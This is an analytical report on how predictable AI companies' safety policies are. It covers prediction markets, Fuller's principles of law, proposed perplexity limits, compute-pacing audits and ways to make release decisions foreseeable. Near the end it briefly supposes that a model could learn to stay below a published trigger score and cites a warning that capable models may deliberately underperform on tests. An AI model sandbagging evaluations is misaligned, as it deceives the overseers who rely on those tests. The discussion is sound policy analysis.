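Markets can also be accurate because some traders know the answer. On 24 June, the price for Fable 5's return by 1 July rose from 28% to 65%, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* The contract for 31 July rose by 23 points, while the one for 26 June fell slightly to 25%. Traders had apparently become much more confident that the model would return soon, though not within two days, and they were right.

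Some of the clearest public signs came after 24 June. The government partly relaxed the order on 26 June. The next day, *Expect Claude Fable 5 to Be Turned Back on* (Pearl, 2026) described an anonymously sourced report that insiders expected the model back in the coming week. Officials and Anthropic staff could have known more than the public on 24 June, so it is reasonable to suspect that someone traded on inside information.

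There are also innocent explanations for the jump, and prices alone can't show who traded or what they knew. The same contract had traded at 78.5% nine days earlier, so the jump reversed only about three-quarters of an earlier fall. FutureSearch's median return date of 2 July implied a just under 50% chance of a return by 1 July, which suggests that 28% was already too low given public information. Trading was also thin in some related contracts. On the day of the jump, Orrery's figure for a return by 30 June was only 41%, 24 points below the contract that ended one day later.

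Trading records can rule out some explanations for a winning bet without showing which one is correct. In November 2026, the analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged 16 newly funded Polymarket accounts that had made about $350,000 by betting on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. According to The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026), public records corroborate some of the individual bets but don't establish that the traders had inside information. The New York Times also raised questions about another trader's winning bets on Senate races, but Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader's wider betting history suggested other explanations.

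Statistical screening has the same weakness. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) searched Polymarket accounts for suspicious patterns and flagged 152 that had won an average of 97.2% of their bets on military subjects and made $8 million in total, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. ACDC acknowledged that luck might explain some of this. Its method also missed Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier whom prosecutors charged in April over trades allegedly based on classified information, because he had built up his position more slowly. A Harvard study estimated possible insider profits across Polymarket at $143 million, but IBTimes UK's *Harvard Study Estimates $143 Million in Polymarket Profits* notes that sudden price moves can also be quick reactions to public news.

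An earlier case led to an argument about whether such trades count as forecasts. A Manifold market had revealed that a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI was coming. In the online discussion *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, one commenter argued that saying something before it happens is a prediction, whatever the source. Another replied that someone who has seen an announcement before publication hasn't predicted it in the ordinary sense. The stricter meaning is more useful for judging safety policies, because an insider's bet can make a market accurate without showing that outsiders could have worked out the answer.

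### No test of the policy text itself

No study appears to have compared forecasts of an AI company's decisions by people who had read its safety policy with forecasts by people who hadn't. The existing forecasts don't allow this comparison, because nobody recorded which forecasters had read the policy, and nobody withheld it from some of them. The survey's organisers also gave all respondents a short description of each risk category in OpenAI's policy, so even those who had never read the policy knew something about it.

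Forecasters had plenty of other information. The Mythos market started with a leak, and traders could see how Anthropic had handled earlier models. News reports also covered parts of the policies. For example, a reader of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) could have forecast the next rating well without reading the framework.

There are also far too few separate events. The survey has three settled ratings from a single company. The eleven market prices in the table cover only four events, all at Anthropic within about six months. Five of the prices are for the return of Fable 5, which depended mainly on the government.

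The 2026 edition of the survey may not add any forecasts of companies' risk ratings. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, and does not mention risk ratings.

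## Whether safety policies should be predictable

A company could make its launches easier to predict by writing more exact release clauses and following them. Whether it should is a separate question, because exact clauses have drawbacks and a company can be predictable without being careful.

### Who gains from a predictable policy

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that people can only follow rules that meet certain basic conditions. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he invented a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew a requirement from each failure. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply only to future conduct, and officials should apply them as written.

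AI companies with safety policies already publish them. They have more trouble writing clear policies, keeping them stable and applying them faithfully, as vague clauses, frequent amendments and disputed launches show.

A clearer and more stable policy would give outsiders time to prepare. A hospital with old software, for example, would want to repair it before the public could use a model that is good at finding flaws. If a policy promised such models to defenders six weeks before anyone else, the hospital's suppliers could plan to repair the software in that time. An announcement can sometimes give outsiders time to prepare too. OpenAI's warning about Astra came 27 days before the release, but nobody outside the company knew at the time how long they had.

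Clear commitments also make breaches easier for outsiders to see and object to, though they don't prevent them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the criticism that companies define their thresholds too loosely to trigger safeguards reliably. The UK government has recommended a stricter test, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards failed a similar test when the company and its critics read it differently. xAI's limit on dishonesty came much closer to passing, but xAI still released a model that exceeded it.

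Rivals might also find it easier to trust one another's restraint. Suppose a company would gain *B* by holding back a dangerous model if its rival did the same, and lose *L* if it held back alone. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *r*, it should do so too when

*r* × *B* > (1 − *r*) × *L*, which means *r* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

If *L* is three times *B*, then *r* must exceed 0.75. Two companies that both prefer restraint could still race if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will hold back. Clear policies and a record of following them might raise that estimate to 80% and lead both to hold back.

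Anthropic's promises about competitors follow similar reasoning. The company expects to often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for those promises are met, and it hopes other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety. But this reasoning assumes that each company would rather hold back if the other did. A company that would rather race could predict when a rival will pause and plan to take the rival's customers then.

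A company's own staff may benefit most from a predictable policy, because they have the test results that outsiders lack. A clear requirement can help them coordinate their work, as Karnofsky believed Anthropic's old policy had done, and it helps employees who want to object. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. An employee can easily show that the company has switched off a required filter, but would struggle to show that it has failed to make "a strong argument" for safety.

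### A promise to release everything

If a company promised to release every model as soon as training ended, and kept that promise, forecasters would predict its releases almost perfectly, but nobody would be any safer. H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection to Fuller's approach. He accepted that law needs principles like Fuller's, but thought them compatible with "very great iniquity", since a cruel government can publish clear rules and apply them faithfully. Fuller doubted that such governments would do so for long, because secret or retroactive rules suit them better. AI companies can keep a weak promise more easily, because it requires them to give up almost nothing.

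Predictability is therefore worth having only in a policy that also demands enough. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, suggests checking whether companies estimate the chance of failing to foresee a dangerous ability, failing to detect it or failing to provide adequate safeguards, and whether they estimate the risk that remains after all available safeguards. The three wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that building superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster.

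Collman and colleagues reviewed five policies, none of which stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. They also point out that a test shows only the least a model can do, since better prompting or further training may bring out more. A rule that allows release below a certain score could therefore be easy to apply and still permit the release of a dangerous model. The companies have since replaced all five texts, but the questions of how much risk to accept and how far to rely on test scores don't depend on the wording of any one version.

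Researchers could measure how demanding a policy is with the same invented cases they use to measure vagueness. Suppose safety experts agree that 20 invented models are too dangerous to release. Readers would all agree that the always-release policy permits every release, so its ambiguity score would be 0, but it would block none of the models. Readers might agree that a second policy forbids 15 of the releases but split evenly on the other five. Its ambiguity score would be worse, at 0.25, but it would clearly block 75% of the dangerous models. The test should also include harmless models, because otherwise a policy of never releasing anything would get a perfect score.

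Too much concern for predictability could also discourage caution. Anthropic's policy gave outsiders no reason to expect that it would withhold Mythos, and a company anxious to look consistent might have released it. One solution is to treat the policy as a minimum. Anthropic does this in its appendix on competitors, where it remains free to be more cautious than its promises require. Customers would still get surprises, such as losing access to a model they had planned to use, but these usually do less harm than an unexpectedly lax release.

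### Rules that go out of date

Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each safety level required. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards, but found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

Anthropic's first policy shows how quickly a fixed rule can become outdated. It called for stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. By October 2024, the company no longer thought that this level justified them, and decided that reaching it should only prompt more tests and faster preparation. It also dropped requirements to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety margin, because new research can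 make such specific methods obsolete.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

All this is a good reason to revise tests often, but a weaker reason to leave the company's response unspecified. A company can let its experts choose new tests for each model and still commit in advance to what it will do if they can't rule out a danger. Anthropic's policy worked this way when the company launched Claude Opus 4. A company could also give an exact rule an expiry date, so that readers would know how long they could rely on it.

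Fuller would probably have accepted part of Anthropic's argument. He warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness. He also thought that a rule nobody can obey leaves officials to choose between punishing people unfairly and ignoring the breach. Anthropic's old promise to pause came close to being such a rule if the strongest security standards were unachievable, as Karnofsky argued.

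Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback. If developers only have to make a strong argument for safety, they may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. The company hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

### The dispute over perplexity

Companies can aim for an exact number and improve their score without making the model any safer. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that all leading developers might share.

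Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, before training the model to act as an assistant.

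On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

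The proposal did not include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, so someone who knew the exact perplexity of OpenAI's next model still could not predict whether the company would stop.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

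OpenAI's own figures support the complaint that perplexity misses a lot. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap for models with published weights. Among such models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would still produce roughly a year of normal progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

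A company could game the number simply by changing how its model divides text. Suppose the model divides a passage into 1,250 tokens and has a perplexity of 5.3. If the company divided the same passage into 1,000 longer tokens, and the model predicted the whole passage equally well, its perplexity would be about 8. The company would appear further from the limit without making the model less capable. Measuring loss per character would prevent this. It would be harder to stop a company from leaving useful data out of pretraining and adding it later.

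Supporters of the measure have reasonable answers to Kaplan's objections. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit in many possible schemes. He adds that the trend within one company's models is informative even if scores from different companies aren't comparable. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had also complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative. Pachocki had wanted limits to use other measurements as well. Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against perplexity as one measure among several. Even without a limit, forecasters can use the published figures as a warning that a much stronger model is coming.

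Limits on computing power involve a similar trade-off. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Counting everything a company does would be simple and hard to game, but it would also restrict safety research. They accept a more complicated definition as long as reasonable experts would largely agree on how to apply it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

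Someone would also have to check the companies' figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that a basic audit of computing records would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. An audit with those checks could easily detect the change in the paper's example, where capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of computing power, but it could not settle a dispute about whether a company was slightly over its limit.

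### What exact triggers could reveal to attackers

How much a published trigger helps attackers depends on the details it includes. They gain almost nothing from reading that a company requires stronger filters once a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But if the policy revealed that the company reviews an account after ten blocked requests, attackers could stop at nine. Forecasters mostly need to know when filters are required and how well they have to work, so companies can leave out many of the details that would help an attacker.

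A model trained on a policy that included an exact trigger score could also, in principle, learn to stay below it. Collman and colleagues warn that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on tests deliberately.

A company could keep the most sensitive figures private and show them to a regulator or an outside reviewer before testing begins. Anthropic already has a similar procedure for its risk reports. It may remove information that could help someone cause harm, but it has to disclose each removal and tries to give a brief reason. In a full external review, the reviewers also judge whether the removals are justified. With a secret trigger, outsiders still could not work out the result themselves, but they would have some assurance that the company had not chosen the figure after seeing the model's score.

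### Making judgment easier to foresee

Companies can keep some room for judgment and still give outsiders a better idea of how they will use it. Courts do this by publishing their reasons and treating them as precedent. Anthropic has a weak version of this. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company promises to keep to that description or to report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. Before each launch, it could also identify the most similar past decision and explain any difference. Readers would gradually learn what the company means by "acceptable" risk. But precedent would have helped little with Astra, because it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

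Worked hypothetical cases can cover models that don't exist yet. US tax regulations explain many of their rules with invented taxpayers, and an AI company could do the same with invented models. One might have filters that stop 99% of dangerous biology requests but that outside testers bypassed after 40 hours. If the company wrote that it would offer this model only to vetted users, readers would learn that it considers those safeguards too weak for a general release. The company could check whether its examples were useful by showing readers half of the cases with its decisions and asking readers to predict its decisions in the rest.

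Advance notice of a finding is simpler, because outsiders don't have to interpret anything. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. That might give outsiders several weeks' warning, but the company could launch the model before the 30 days were up. A fixed gap of two weeks between the finding and the launch would guarantee some notice, but competitors would also learn what was coming. Pachocki accepted a similar drawback in publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, because shared safety measures seemed more urgent.

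Outsiders could get even earlier warning if companies reported on the smaller skills that a dangerous ability requires. Pistillo calls these "precursory capabilities" and wants standards bodies to agree on an industry-wide list. If a model had four of the five skills an attack required, forecasters could raise their estimate for the next model before any company announced a finding. Forecasters who relied on the list could still be wrong if a model gained several skills at once or found a way to cause the same harm without one of them.

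Outside reviewers could press a company to explain why it had treated two similar models differently. Anthropic commissions a review roughly once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its judgments were sound. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a more ambitious plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would help forecasters most if they published their reading of the policy before a launch, because a review published afterwards can help only with later decisions.

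All these practices are voluntary unless the law requires them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators start mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and move towards specific rules as they gain expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are changing quickly, that companies are best placed to develop new safety practices even though their incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

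Some parts of the policies seem readier for rules than others. Kaplow's analysis favours rules when the same situation keeps recurring, and companies have now used filters for dangerous biology questions on a series of models. A regulator could begin with a minimum standard for those filters and a fixed notice period. Automated research is much less ready for rules, because Anthropic has often had to reword its threshold for it.

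The approach also relies on someone other than the company to interpret the principles. A regulator that applied "acceptable risk" to many companies could publish its decisions, and outsiders could use them to predict later ones. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are good enough. California's law gives companies much of the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues want, but doesn't guarantee the close oversight they recommend alongside it.
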